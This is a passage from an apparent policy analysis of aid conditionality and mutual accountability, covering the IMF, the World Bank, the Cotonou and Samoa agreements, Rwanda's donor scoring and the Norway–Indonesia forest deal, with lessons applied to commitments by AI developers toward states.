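ECDPM's *When Agreement Breaks Down, What Next* describes Article 96, together with the rarely used Article 97, as easily the most controversial part of the agreement. This is probably partly because Article 96 did not require an independent finding of breach. The complaining party judged for itself whether the consultations had produced an acceptable solution, and then chose the measures. An author writing from the ACP side for ECDPM argued that consultations should follow exhaustive dialogue and need not end in measures at all. The equality between the parties was also largely formal, because the EU could suspend aid to an ACP state but few ACP states had anything comparable to withhold.

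The parties signed the Samoa Agreement, Cotonou's successor, on 15 November 2023 and began to apply it provisionally on 1 January 2024. By 20 May 2024, 70 of the 79 members of the ACP states' organisation had signed, according to the European Parliament's *Samoa agreement*. Like the *Draft ACP-EU Partnership Agreement* (2020), the signed text keeps human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law as an essential element. Article 101 contains its equivalent of Cotonou's Article 96.

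Citizens' groups in Jamaica raised a similar objection to the new clause, Article 101(7), complaining that it would tie undefined human rights obligations to trade sanctions (Jamaica Observer, 2023). The Jamaican government replied that the agreement would not supersede domestic law. That does not address the threat of sanctions, because a partner can withhold a benefit without any change to Jamaican law. The groups had a point about vagueness, since governments can agree much more easily on whether central bank lending passed a ceiling than on whether a state respects democratic principles.

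### Payment by results

Under payment by results, the donor pays for an outcome after it has happened and lets the recipient decide how to achieve it. In 2010, Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, proposed an especially simple version called Cash on Delivery aid. Their main example was a payment of $200 for each additional child who completed primary school and took a test.

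The parties first agree on an indicator, a baseline, a price per unit and usually a maximum payment. The recipient then does whatever it thinks will work and reports its results. An independent auditor checks the report, and the donor pays for the units the auditor confirms.

Suppose 40,000 children a year sit the final primary school exam, and a donor offers $200 for each child above that number. A year later the education ministry reports 43,000. An auditor visits a sample of schools and concludes that the true figure is 42,500. The donor pays $500,000 for the 2,500 additional children, instead of the $600,000 it would have owed on the ministry's figure. If only 39,000 children had sat the exam, the ministry would have received nothing, however much it had spent on schools.

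The baseline matters as much as the audit. If population growth alone would have raised the number to 41,500, the programme added only 1,000 children, and the donor in effect paid $500 for each of them. The donor also pays only for the measured result, so a ministry could earn the full payment by making unprepared pupils sit the exam.

Payment by results gives the donor less discretion than an IMF or MCC agreement does. Once the auditor has reported, the formula sets the exact sum owed, so a donor that pays late or too little is plainly in breach. The recipient still needs an enforceable contract, or at least a donor that cares about its reputation. The method also works best for results that can be counted in units. It is hard to price a single large act this way, such as a developer's decision to hold back a dangerous model.

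### Mutual accountability and the Paris Declaration

In each of these arrangements, the recipient faces most of the checks. Donors can also break promises, for example by paying late, sending money outside the national budget or overloading a small ministry with separate missions and reports. A finance minister who cannot rely on a promised grant may have to cancel the spending it was meant to cover.

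Donor and recipient governments tried to address this in the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness of March 2005. It had five principles: recipients should lead their own development strategies, donors should align their aid with those strategies, donors should coordinate with each other, everyone should manage for results, and both sides should answer for their promises. Under the last principle, mutual accountability, donors promised timely and full information about their aid, and recipient governments promised parliaments a stronger role in development strategies and budgets. Both promised to review each other's progress at country level.

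The declaration included twelve indicators with targets for 2010. Several applied mainly to donors, who were, for example, to halve the share of aid that did not arrive in the year it was scheduled and to carry out 40 percent of their missions jointly. Every recipient country was also supposed to have a mutual review in place by 2010. There was no penalty for missing a target, but the declaration at least gave both sides duties that outsiders could measure.

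### How Rwanda scored its donors

Rwanda went further and scored its donors individually. Its Donor Performance Assessment Framework, which it introduced towards the end of the 2000s, set targets for donors and drew on the Paris indicators and Rwanda's own aid policy. A separate Common Performance Assessment Framework set targets for the government in areas such as health and public finance. Donors that gave budget support, meaning money paid directly into the national budget, used reviews of the government's targets when they decided how much to release.

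Each year the finance ministry collected figures from the donors and compared them with the targets. It looked at how much of each donor's aid appeared in the national budget, how much arrived on time, and how much went through Rwanda's own financial systems. A donor that had scheduled $50 million for the year and delivered $40 million of it that year would have delivered 80 percent on time. The ministry put the results in a colour-coded table, discussed it with the donors at a joint meeting and published it.

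Publishing a separate score for each named donor removed a weakness of the Paris targets. When a country reports only an average for all donors, each can blame the others for a poor result. Verification was weaker, because much of the data came from the donors themselves.

The two frameworks also had very different sanctions. The government could lose part of its budget support if it missed its targets, while a donor that missed its own received a poor rating and perhaps faced an uncomfortable meeting. Rwanda could in theory have refused money from a persistently poor performer, but that would have hurt Rwanda as well.

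### The five arrangements compared

The table below compares the five arrangements on the six parts of a conditional commitment. R marks a part that binds the recipient, D marks one that binds the donor, and "both" marks one that binds both sides. Donors have real duties under all five arrangements, but a recipient cannot impose a financial penalty under any of them on a donor that fails to perform.

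| Part | IMF programme | MCC compact | Cotonou and Samoa Agreements | Payment by results | Rwanda's two frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Test date or scheduled review (R) | Breach, decline in eligibility or US security finding (R) | Alleged breach of an essential element (both) | Confirmed result above the baseline (D) | Annual review (both) |
| Duty | Meet criteria and carry out agreed policies (R) | Carry out the compact and keep up eligibility standards (R) | Respect human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law (both) | Report results honestly and admit the auditor (R) | Meet the government's targets (R) |
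| Verification | IMF staff and Board (R) | MCC staff and outside indicators (R) | The parties themselves, in consultations (both) | Independent auditor (both) | Joint review, partly of donors' own data (both) |
| Sanction | Delayed or lost tranche, unless waived (R) | Withheld payment, suspension, termination or repayment (R) | Appropriate measures, with suspension as a last resort (both, on paper) | No payment (R) | Possible loss of budget support (R); poor published score (D) |
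| Counter-duty | Release the money if the Board is satisfied (D) | Fund the agreed projects and publish the compact (D) | Meet the same standards and lift measures when the reasons end (both) | Pay the agreed price per unit (D) | Meet targets on timing and use of national systems (D) |
| Exit | End of the loan period, or earlier if the country abandons the programme (both) | Either party may leave without cause (both) | Formal notice, six months under Cotonou (both) | End of the contract, or as its terms allow (both) | Either side may stop taking part (both) |

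## Did conditions change what aid recipients did?

Conditions on aid seem to have changed recipients' policies much less than donors hoped. The best-known studies, which mostly cover World Bank and IMF loans made between 1980 and 2005, found that a government's domestic politics predicted reform better than anything the lender did. They also found that lenders often paid governments that had not complied, which makes it hard to tell whether conditions would work if lenders enforced them.

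Many of these studies look at structural adjustment loans. In the 1980s aid agencies moved much of their money from roads and dams to these loans, which they made on the condition that recipients reform their policies, for example by cutting budget deficits or freeing trade.

### What predicted a successful reform

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, asked whether the success of reform programmes depended on domestic politics or the lender's effort. They started with 272 World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and had nearly complete data for 182. The Bank's evaluation department, which reported to the board rather than to management, had judged whether each loan's reform programme met its objectives. It rated 65 of the 182, or 36 percent, as failures.

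The ratings are subjective, but they match some measurable economic outcomes. For example, the change in inflation from a programme's start to three years after it closed was about 33 percentage points better for programmes rated successful than for those rated failures.

| Average for each group | 117 successes | 65 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Government democratically elected | 50.4% | 32.3% |
| Government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
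| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff-weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

The successful and failed loans had almost the same number of conditions and were almost the same size, but they went to different kinds of government. By the study's estimates, a reform begun by a recently elected government had about a 95 percent chance of success, other things equal, compared with about 65 percent under an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. Political instability and deep ethnic division lowered the chance further.

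The model classified 75 percent of the programmes correctly from these political facts alone. Since 64 percent of the programmes succeeded, predicting success every time would have scored only about 11 percentage points lower. The model also had the advantage of being tested on the same loans used to build it.

Failed loans took almost 50% more staff time to supervise than successful ones, but supervision probably did not cause the failures, because the Bank assigned more staff to loans that were already in trouble. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson used variables such as a country's region and population, which affected how much staff time a loan received but, they argued, did not directly affect whether the reform succeeded. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision had a statistically significant effect on success.

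The correction also more than doubled the margins of error, so Dollar and Svensson could have missed a moderate benefit from supervision. The result for the number of conditions is weaker still, because they dropped that variable before the correction when it showed no relationship with success. If the Bank set more conditions for governments it trusted less, the uncorrected comparison could hide a benefit.

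The study also could not test whether conditional lending works at all, because every programme in the sample had a conditional loan. Dollar and Svensson acknowledged this, and added that a comparison group without such loans would be hard to find, since virtually every modern reform programme has received financial aid. They did show that, among governments that had already accepted a loan, extra conditions and extra staff time did not visibly raise the chance of reform.

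### Did payment depend on compliance?

Zambia received four structural adjustment loans from the World Bank in the 1980s, worth $212 million in total. The Bank's evaluators later judged that three of the four had failed, yet the Bank had cancelled less than 2 percent of the money.

Zambia was not unusual. Svensson (2003) looked for the same pattern across 200 structural adjustment programmes in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?*. The share of the committed money a government received was uncorrelated with whether it carried out the agreed reforms, as he recounts in *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006). If the lender had enforced its conditions, governments that reformed should have received a larger share of the committed money.

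But an average across all borrowers can hide differences between them. In *The political economy of conditionality*, Kilby (2009) used data on 97 countries with active adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005 to test whether the World Bank was stricter with some countries than with others. He counted a country as friendly to the United States if its UN votes in the previous year were closer to the American position on issues the State Department called important than on all issues together.

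Kilby used inflation and the exchange rate as rough signs of compliance because the Bank did not publish the conditions and payment schedules in a form he could use. Adjustment loans often required governments to devalue their currencies, and high inflation can indicate an excessive budget deficit. Among countries that were not friendly to the United States, inflation 20 percentage points higher was associated with about $16 million less from the Bank in a year, compared with a typical payment of about $119 million. Countries in this group that failed to devalue also received less. Among friendly countries, neither inflation nor the exchange rate was significantly linked to payments.

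The same broad pattern appeared in both halves of the period and in most regions, and it was absent in years when a country had no adjustment loan. That absence makes it less likely that the Bank was simply slower to pay out in badly run economies. The pattern had some exceptions. From 1995, countries friendly to America did lose money for failing to devalue, though less than others did. The test is also indirect, because inflation can rise without any breach of a loan's terms, and the Bank may have set easier terms for America's friends. Kilby doubts that easier terms could explain the whole difference.

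Friendly countries made up 87 percent of his observations. If that share is typical, enforcement was the exception, which would help explain why Svensson found no relationship on average.

The IMF suspends payments more readily but has a different form of the same problem. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) uses monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 and cites a survey by the IMF's own researchers, which found that 70 percent of its programmes in the 1990s were interrupted for non-compliance at some point. In most cases the IMF stopped the money automatically when a country missed a performance criterion. Politics influenced the Executive Board's later decisions about how soon lending could resume and whether to soften the terms.

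Stone measured how long each country lost access to IMF money after breaking the IMF's terms. Countries with influential patrons had shorter suspensions. He judged influence by the amount of American aid a country received, its membership of the institutions that Britain and France maintain with their former colonies, and its votes at the UN. Favoured countries were also suspended more often, which Stone attributes to their breaking their conditions more often, since a short suspension did little to deter the next breach.

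Lenders sometimes justify leniency by arguing that cutting off a fragile country could bring down its government. Stone found no evidence that countries in good standing with the IMF had fewer coup attempts. In his data, parliamentary cabinets without an IMF programme in good standing did fall sooner, which gives the argument a little more support. But the causation could run the other way, because a government about to collapse is also likely to miss its targets.

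### Why lenders paid anyway

One explanation is pressure to disburse. Aid officials do better by spending their budgets than by holding money back. Svensson cites a study of Sida, Sweden's aid agency, in which only 2 percent of the staff interviewed said that promotions depended on how well past projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments paid out as much as 40 percent of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle. A former Sida chief economist wrote that boards and parliamentary committees notice unspent money and may cut the next year's allocation. By the time anyone evaluates a project, most of the people responsible have moved to other jobs.

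The way agencies budget makes this worse. Parliament or head office usually assigns money to a country first, and local staff decide later whether to release it. By then the money often has no other use, so local staff see little benefit in withholding it.

Svensson's remedy is to make countries compete for aid. Suppose a donor has $300 million for three countries. Usually it promises $100 million to each, so paying a government that has done nothing takes no money from the others. Under Svensson's method, the donor promises the $300 million to the group and divides it according to how well each country performs. Paying the worst performer then leaves less for countries that did better. Comparing the countries also helps the donor judge effort, since a drought or a fall in export prices that hits all three will lower all three results.

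Competition would do less to counter pressure from powerful governments. Pakistan lost access to IMF money when it tested nuclear weapons and regained it in 2001, when it agreed to help the American campaign against the Taliban. Stone points out that neither decision had anything to do with how Pakistan ran its economy. Kilby quotes the economist Ravi Kanbur, who thought French and American pressure led the World Bank to pay Zaire and Senegal repeatedly.

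Stone argues that the two explanations call for conflicting remedies. If IMF staff are lax because lending justifies their budget, member governments should watch them more closely and give them less discretion. If member governments are the ones who prevent enforcement, closer control would make matters worse, and the IMF needs more independence from them. Stone found weak enforcement in the countries that mattered most to leading donors, which fits interference better than lax staff. Kilby's results also fit interference better, because officials under pressure to spend would have gone easy on every borrower. That pressure may still be real, but it cannot explain the difference between friendly and unfriendly countries.

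Compassion could also make a lender reluctant to carry out a threat to stop payments to a poor country. Kilby found little evidence of this at the World Bank. After he allowed for the size of the original loans, poverty and natural disasters had no clear effect on payments, and countries that had recently come out of a civil war received only slightly more.

The conditions may have been hard to police. With an average of about 45 conditions per loan, officials can excuse many minor breaches, and a government can meet many small requirements without changing much. Monitors can also look in the wrong place. In Uganda in the 1990s, central budget records suggested that grants for primary schools were flowing regularly, but official figures showed no increase in enrolment despite a large rise in education spending. Researchers had to survey 250 schools to trace the money. Svensson uses the case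 to show how little donors knew about the effects of the programmes they funded.

### Selection and ownership

Critics and defenders of conditionality both have to account for selection effects, because countries that receive loans often differ from the others beforehand. Governments usually turn to the IMF when they are already in trouble. If their economies then do worse than those of countries without loans, the crisis may be responsible rather than the conditions. In Africa, for example, 35 countries spent a combined 205.5 years in IMF programmes after 1990, in a region where about 17 percent of countries were in civil war at any given time. A simple comparison with calmer countries would make almost any kind of lending look harmful.

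Selection can also make conditions look more effective than they are. A government that has already decided to cut its deficit has good reason to accept a loan that requires it to do so. The lender then records a success, although the reform would have happened anyway. Dollar and Svensson therefore advise lenders to look for governments that already want to reform, and not to expect to create them. Aid agencies call a government's own commitment to a reform "ownership", and many now treat it as a requirement for success.

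Even if ownership is what matters, conditions can help a willing government keep its word. A finance minister who wants to cut subsidies can tell opponents that the loan depends on it, and private investors may believe in a reform more readily if reversing it would cost the government money. Kilby summarises supporting work by the political scientist James Vreeland, who found that governments were more likely to enter IMF agreements when more people at home could veto their policies, as one would expect if ministers were using the IMF to overcome resistance. The effect was weaker in countries friendly to the United States, where a threat to withhold money would have been less believable.

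This use of conditions depends on enforcement. More than a third of programmes failed, and the money was usually paid anyway, so Dollar and Svensson concluded that an adjustment loan was not a very good signal to investors that a government was serious. Lenient treatment of unwilling governments therefore made the promises of willing ones less believable.

Reformers have concluded that lenders should set a few measurable conditions that the borrower itself wants, and should reward countries for what they have already done. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?* takes the second idea furthest, recommending long-term, predictable aid for countries whose policies are likely to help the poor, instead of payments tied to promised reforms. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) describes the Bank's later retreat from its much-criticised earlier programme. It suggests that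 the Bank was trying to protect its own legitimacy, because donor control cannot explain the change.

The evidence for ownership is stronger than the evidence for short lists of conditions. Dollar and Svensson's political results fit the view that willing governments succeed, although they measured elections and stability rather than willingness itself. Their data do not show that a loan with ten conditions does better than one with forty. The argument for fewer conditions is mainly common sense. A lender can check ten conditions properly, and its officials will find it harder to overlook one failure among ten. As with payment by results, a government can meet a measurable condition without achieving its purpose. The Bank's evaluators guarded against this by judging whether reform had taken place rather than just counting the conditions met.

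### What carries over to AI developers

The findings about lenders probably apply here better than the findings about borrowers. A ministry that has promised a data centre and reserved grid capacity for it is in much the same position as an aid official near the end of the budget year. Refusing the connection would leave the capacity idle and embarrass the minister. If several developers were waiting for the same capacity, as in Svensson's competition between countries, the ministry could take the share of a developer that broke its commitments and give it to another. However, only a few companies build frontier models, and a small host state may have just one applicant.

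Political exemptions seem at least as likely for AI developers. A home state may depend on a developer for military or intelligence work, or want it to stay ahead of foreign rivals. If the pattern Stone found held here, the developer most valuable to its home state would break its promises most often and be punished least. That would be a bad result because the same developer would probably also have the most capable models. An automatic penalty would help only at the start. Most IMF suspensions were automatic too, but the borrowers' patrons got their way when the Board decided whether to resume lending.

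Selection will also make agreements with developers harder to judge, because a company that signs may already intend to do what it promises. This may have happened with the White House commitments of 2023. A developer is most likely to keep promises that suit its own plans, but a government gains most from promises that don't, such as delaying a profitable release. For those promises, the government cannot follow Dollar and Svensson's recommendation to look for willing partners, because it needs dangerous developers to comply as well as careful ones.

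Much of the evidence on why reforms failed depends on the recipient being a poor government. Election dates, ethnic divisions and coups have no close equivalent in a company. A finance minister can sincerely promise to lower inflation and then lose control of parliament or the army. A chief executive who promises testers thirty days with a model can usually give the order. Some promises will still be beyond a company's technical ability, such as a promise to make a model reliably safe if nobody knows how. But a missed deadline for access or disclosure is more likely to be a choice. That strengthens the case for penalties, because they can change a company's behavior when it is able to comply.

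Withholding a benefit from a company is also easier to defend than withholding aid. When a donor stops aid, patients and schoolchildren may suffer for their government's decisions. The developer and its investors bear most of the loss if a ministry delays a grid connection, although local workers and customers can also be hurt.

The size of the threat is harder to compare. By 2000, development assistance to the average African country exceeded 10 percent of its GDP, yet governments that relied this heavily on aid still broke its conditions. A frontier developer can raise money from investors and build in another country, so losing one site may matter less to it than losing a loan does to a finance ministry, though losing access to a large home market would matter far more.

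## Did mutual accountability hold donors to their promises?

Mutual accountability got donors to keep some of their promises, mostly those their local offices could carry out cheaply. It did little to secure long-term funding, and it did not stop donors from suspending aid. Most recipients could not penalise a donor, but Indonesia had some power over Norway. It ended their agreement over a payment Norway had not made, and signed a new one a year later.

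### What happened to the Paris targets

In 2011 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 78 recipient countries to see whether donors and recipients had met the Paris Declaration's targets for 2010. *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (OECD, 2011) reports that they met one of the 13 targets for which the OECD had data. The table lists eight of these targets.

| Promise | Mainly up to | Result in 2010 | Target |
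|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a sound development strategy | Recipients | 37% | 75% |
| Countries with better public financial management than in 2005 | Recipients | 38% | 50% |
| Countries with a mutual review in place | Both | 38% | 100% |
| Aid to government that appears in its budget | Both | 41% | 85% |
| Aid paid in the scheduled year and recorded in the government's accounts | Both | 43% | 71% |
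| Donor missions carried out jointly | Donors | 19% | 40% |
| Separate units that donors set up to run their projects | Donors | 1,158 | 565 |
| Technical aid delivered through coordinated programmes | Donors | 57% | 50% |

The declaration contributed little even to the one success, on technical aid. Donors had already passed that target by 2007, and the OECD found only a small improvement on 2005 among the 32 countries it could compare over the whole period.

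Recipients missed their targets too, but the OECD judged that they had gone further than donors in keeping their promises. Many had reformed their planning and budgeting, partly to persuade donors to send money through government systems instead of running projects themselves. Donors sent 48 percent of their aid to governments through those systems, up from 40 percent, but they did not systematically use them more in countries where the systems had become more reliable. A finance ministry that improved its systems therefore could not count on donors to use them more.

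To meet the indicator on mutual accountability, a country needed an aid policy, targets for both the government and its donors, and a regular discussion of the results that included a broad range of ministries and donors. Thirty of the 78 countries met all three requirements. Among the 32 countries that the OECD could compare over time, 14 met them in 2005, 12 in 2007 and 16 in 2010, although the OECD applied its criteria more strictly in the last survey, which may hide some progress. The criteria in a UN survey from the same period included targets for individual donors and an annual high-level discussion, and only four of 76 countries met all of them.

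These figures can't show whether the declaration caused the progress that did occur. The OECD did not try to explain the causes, and it had no group of donors outside the agreement for comparison. *The Paris Declaration evaluation and the road to Busan* (Rafiei, 2011) summarises a separate evaluation, based on 22 country studies, that also found progress, though at a disappointing speed.

### The latest monitoring round

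The Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation, a forum of governments, donors and other groups, took over the monitoring after 2011. Fewer governments now take part. OECD and UNDP (2019) covers 86 partner countries and territories for the 2018 round, and the OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective Progress Report 2026* (2026) covers 44 for the 2023–26 round.

The share of aid recorded in recipients' budgets fell from 61 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2026, though some of the fall could be because a different set of countries reported. Few countries have a good mutual accountability mechanism. More than half have a policy on development cooperation, but these policies often lack specific roles and targets for the parties. Donors are still fairly reliable within a single year but poor at telling governments what to expect over several years.

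Donors have also cut their aid sharply. Focus 2030 (2026), a campaigning organisation, calls the decline unprecedented and attributes 96 percent of the reductions to the G7 countries. None of the reviews gave recipients a way to prevent such cuts, and a donor that has scored well on punctuality can still halve its programme the following year.

### Did low scores change what donors did?

Rwanda and Mozambique are a better test than the global averages because both scored donors every year. The *Donor Performance Assessment Framework (DPAF) FY 2013-2014* (2015), from Rwanda's Ministry of Finance and Economic Planning, gives five years of results for the 14 donors that completed their entries in its database.

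| Indicator | 2009/10 | 2011/12 | 2013/14 | Target for 2013/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions carried out jointly | 21% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aid paid in the year it was scheduled | 73% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Aid recorded in the national budget | 67% | 63% | 64% | 85% |
| Donors that gave an indication of aid for the next three years | 44% | 69% | 43% | 100% |

Donors improved on joint missions and punctuality. The ministry warned that its method made punctuality look better than it was, because a donor could score above 100 percent by paying money that had been due the previous year. On the other two indicators, donors ended roughly where they had started. The ministry noted that the share of aid included in Rwanda's budget was the same as the 64 percent average for all recipient countries in a 2014 survey. Most of those countries had nothing like Rwanda's scoring system.

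The difference probably depends on who could act on the score. The head of a donor's local office can arrange a joint visit with another embassy, but a three-year spending plan usually needs approval from headquarters or a parliament. Rwanda's ministry concluded that better medium-term predictability would require policy changes at donor headquarters. Officials in many of the countries the OECD surveyed in 2011 also blamed headquarters for the lack of progress.

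Publicity had a visible effect in at least one case. In *Turning the tables on the donors in Rwanda*, Leach (2009), who headed the British aid department's work in Rwanda, described the new scoring of donors. When a reader of his official blog asked about Britain's own score, he had to find the final figures and then discussed them with readers. This was a limited form of accountability, because a donor can explain a bad score without changing anything.

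The scores also covered only aid to the public sector. In 2013, such aid made up 29 percent of American aid to Rwanda and 9 percent of Swedish aid, so a donor could give most of its aid in ways that Rwanda did not score.

Mutual accountability faced its hardest test in 2012, when UN experts reported that Rwanda was supporting rebels in eastern Congo and donors suspended general budget support. The share of budget-support donors that fully kept to their joint memorandum with Rwanda fell from 100 percent to 29 percent. The next year the ministry marked that indicator "N/A" because the memorandum was no longer in use. Donors may have had good reasons to suspend the money, but the framework could only record that they had departed from the memorandum. The ministry says the suspension slowed Rwanda's growth. The government was still scoring donors in its *External Development Finance Report 2018/19*.

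Mozambique signed a memorandum with its budget-support donors earlier, in 2004, and the donors had to report each year on their own commitments, as the G15 Programme Aid Partners noted in their first review. The donors hired Ernst & Young to review their performance in 2005. *Review of the PAPs' Performance in 2005 and PAPs' PAF Matrix Targets* (2006) found that all 14 donors with an agreed payment schedule had kept to it. However, five of the 17 donors failed to report their spending every quarter, and the group held nine missions related to budget support instead of the planned two. No donor offered commitments that rolled forward each year, and most faced legal obstacles to doing so.

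The Mozambican review coincided with some changes. Eight donors had negotiated exceptions to the common terms, such as a right to their own audits. Four had decided to give theirs up, and a fifth had dropped one of its two. Peer comparison would be expected to have roughly this effect, because donors with exceptions had to list them beside donors that had none. However, much of the evidence came from questionnaires that the donors filled in themselves, and the consultant recorded some answers as claims.

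By the 2011 review, donors had met only eight of 21 targets, according to newsmoz's *Donors promise continued budget support* (2011). This result can't be compared directly with 2005 because the targets had changed and the government, rather than a consultant, now did the scoring. Donors still promised to continue their budget support.

Evaluators disagreed about how much the system had achieved. An evaluation for DFID, the British aid department, found that it had improved predictability and mutual accountability, though DFID was one of the donors the system scored. A study hosted by SARPN, a southern African research network, found better predictability only in the short term. It also found that many donors did not know their own performance indicators well, which limits how much embarrassment or competition could have influenced them.

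The UN is more favourable to scoring in general, and concluded from its survey that targets for individual donors and annual reviews of them are essential to progress. But governments that can set up such a system may also be better at negotiating with donors in other ways. Rwanda's results suggest that scoring helps coordination more than money.

### Afghanistan's Tokyo framework

In July 2012 the Afghan government and its donors agreed on the Tokyo Mutual Accountability Framework. NATO forces were due to end their combat mission in 2014, and Afghanistan wanted a promise that civilian aid would continue afterward.

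Donors pledged $16 billion through 2015. They also reaffirmed promises to send at least half of their development aid through the Afghan budget and to align 80 percent of it with the government's priority programmes. The share going to incentive funding that rewarded reform was to reach 10 percent by 2014 and 20 percent by 2024.

Afghanistan promised to hold credible presidential elections in 2014 and parliamentary elections in 2015, and to raise government revenue from 11 percent of GDP to 15 percent by 2016. It also promised to enforce its law on violence against women and to pursue the people responsible for the collapse of Kabul Bank, whose insiders had taken hundreds of millions of dollars. Senior officials from both sides would meet regularly to review progress.

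The promises were more specific than those in most mutual agreements, but they were uneven between the two sides. Afghanistan's included dates and specified which laws were involved. Donors had first made the promise about the Afghan budget in 2010, on the condition that the government managed money better and reduced corruption, so they could fail to keep it and say that Afghanistan had not qualified.

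Afghanistan missed several of its main targets. Revenue fell below 9 percent of GDP in 2014. The presidential election that year led to allegations of massive fraud, an audit of every ballot and a US-brokered power-sharing deal. The parliamentary election took place in October 2018, three years late.

Donors imposed only small penalties because they feared that a large cut would bring down an Afghan government they had spent a decade supporting. Norway trimmed its aid in 2013, citing corruption and a lack of progress on women's rights, and the United States tied a comparatively small part of its funding to the Afghan targets. In 2015 the two sides replaced the framework, and in 2016 donors pledged a further $15.2 billion for the next four years. This leniency resembles what Stone and Kilby found in the enforcement of loans to politically important countries.

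The framework never covered the donors' most important decision, the withdrawal of US troops. The United States agreed to this with the Taliban in February 2020, in talks that excluded the Afghan government. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, donors stopped development aid almost at once. Foreign grants had been paying for about three quarters of Afghan public spending.

Mutual review could not have been expected to govern a war, but the Afghan case still shows that a review is of little use to a party that would collapse without the other. Afghanistan could complain about late or off-budget aid, but it could not credibly refuse the money. Donors could have withheld the money but mostly chose not to, until they withdrew nearly all of it. The framework was also a lot of work for a weak state. The OECD had warned in 2011 that such arrangements placed heavy demands on staff and institutions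 in countries like Afghanistan.

### Norway and Indonesia's forests

Norway's agreement with Indonesia was a form of payment by results. In a letter of intent signed in May 2010, Norway promised up to $1 billion if Indonesia reduced greenhouse gas emissions from deforestation and peatland destruction. Norway would pay some of the money for preparation and most of it after reductions were verified. Indonesia promised a two-year suspension of new concessions to convert natural forest and peatland.

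Indonesia introduced the suspension in May 2011, several months later than planned and with exemptions for existing permits. It renewed the suspension repeatedly and made it permanent in 2019. Deforestation remained high for years, partly because so many existing permits were exempt, and Norway made no payments for results.

Deforestation then fell in 2016–17. After independent verification, the two governments agreed in 2020 that Norway would pay for a reduction of about 11.2 million tonnes in carbon dioxide emissions. At $5 a tonne, this came to $56 million. The reduction was measured against the average of earlier years, so Indonesia may have earned some of the money because of wetter weather and lower palm oil prices, but Norway had accepted the method.

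The money still didn't arrive. Indonesia had set up an environment fund to receive it, and the governments spent more than a year negotiating the legal terms for the transfer. Indonesia ended the agreement on 10 September 2021. Its foreign ministry cited a lack of concrete progress on Norway's obligation to pay. Norway replied that talks on the transfer had been constructive and were still under way.

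A year later, in September 2022, the two governments signed a new memorandum of understanding. Norway agreed the following month to pay the $56 million through Indonesia's fund, more than five years after the reductions it was paying for. In 2023 it promised another $100 million for reductions made in the two years after those.

Indonesia's withdrawal probably helped get Norway to pay, although Norway might have paid anyway once the legal work was finished. Indonesia could leave without much financial loss because $56 million was tiny for an economy of more than $1 trillion. Norway had made forest protection a prominent part of its climate policy, and few other countries had as much tropical forest to protect as Indonesia. Indonesia also kept its ban on new concessions after it left, so its exit reduced Norway's influence and prestige without undoing the forest policy.

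The contract's weak point was that it set no date or legal route for Norway's payment, although the parties had agreed on a price per tonne and on how to measure and verify Indonesia's performance. An AI developer could face the same problem if it gave a government's testers early access to a model and then waited years for a promised grid connection. Like Indonesia, the developer could refuse to continue, but only if it still had something the government wanted, such as access to its next model.

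### Duties when companies join

These reviews have often not covered companies and private foundations. The OECD found in 2011 that country-level reviews covered its members' aid agencies far better than they covered global funds, charities and foundations, many of which had no staff in the country.

Such organisations now work with governments in large partnerships such as Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. *Promises Kept?* (Erdem Türkelli, 2022) argues that many of these partnerships lack clear standards, a structure that makes them answer to developing states, and a remedy when they fail. The law that governs public bodies does not cover international partnerships, and some negotiate legal immunity in the countries where they work. A health ministry may therefore have nowhere to take a complaint about a broken promise, even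 if it has a seat on the partnership's board.

She proposes common reporting standards and a rotating peer review, like the one in which UN members examine each other's human rights records. This would make donors' conduct more public and easier to compare, and it could check whether they had paid what they pledged, but it would not give the ministry anything to withhold. Rwanda's experience suggests that such a review might improve reporting and coordination without making funding much more secure.

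The UK government's 2026 *Global Partnerships Compact* is worded more loosely than the Paris Declaration. It assigns roles to governments, companies, charities and others. For example, the private sector will "invest responsibly" and governments will "align support with national and local priorities". The main text sets no targets, deadlines or penalties. It leaves detailed commitments to an annex that will change over time, and signatories may choose which actions to support.

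The compact also puts donor and recipient governments under one heading. A single sentence commits "governments" to align their support, which is a duty for donors, and to strengthen public institutions, which is largely one for recipients. Under the compact, "technology and knowledge actors" will support safe digital transformation and share their expertise. An AI developer could sign, back one training programme and refuse a host state's request to test its models without breaching the main text.

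## When does each side gain by keeping the agreement?

A developer gains by keeping a promise when it expects to lose at least as much by breaking it as by keeping it. A state gains by punishing a breach when the breaches this would prevent matter more to it than what it would lose by punishing. Lenders often paid governments that had broken loan conditions, partly because refusing would have hurt the lenders too. A state that relies on a developer's models could similarly leave a breach unpunished because punishing the developer would hurt the state.

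### The developer's condition

Let G be what the developer gains by breaking a promise, such as the extra profit from releasing a model before the government's testers have finished. Let p be the probability that the state detects the breach, q the probability that it then imposes the sanction, and S the developer's loss if it does. A developer that cares only about expected profit keeps the promise if:

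G ≤ p × q × S

This reasoning draws on the economic analysis of deterrence, which *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, in its modern form, to Gary Becker in 1968. The paper's basic version has a single probability of being caught and fined. The version used here separates detection from punishment because a state can know about a breach and decide to overlook it.

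Suppose breaking the promise is worth $5 billion. The table shows how large the sanction must be at different values of p and q. It also shows how profitable a breach the state could deter with a fine of $1.95 billion. That fine is 3 percent, a rate used in EU law, of an assumed turnover of $65 billion. All inputs are illustrative.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of sanction once detected (q) | Sanction needed to deter a $5bn gain | Largest gain a $1.95bn fine would deter |
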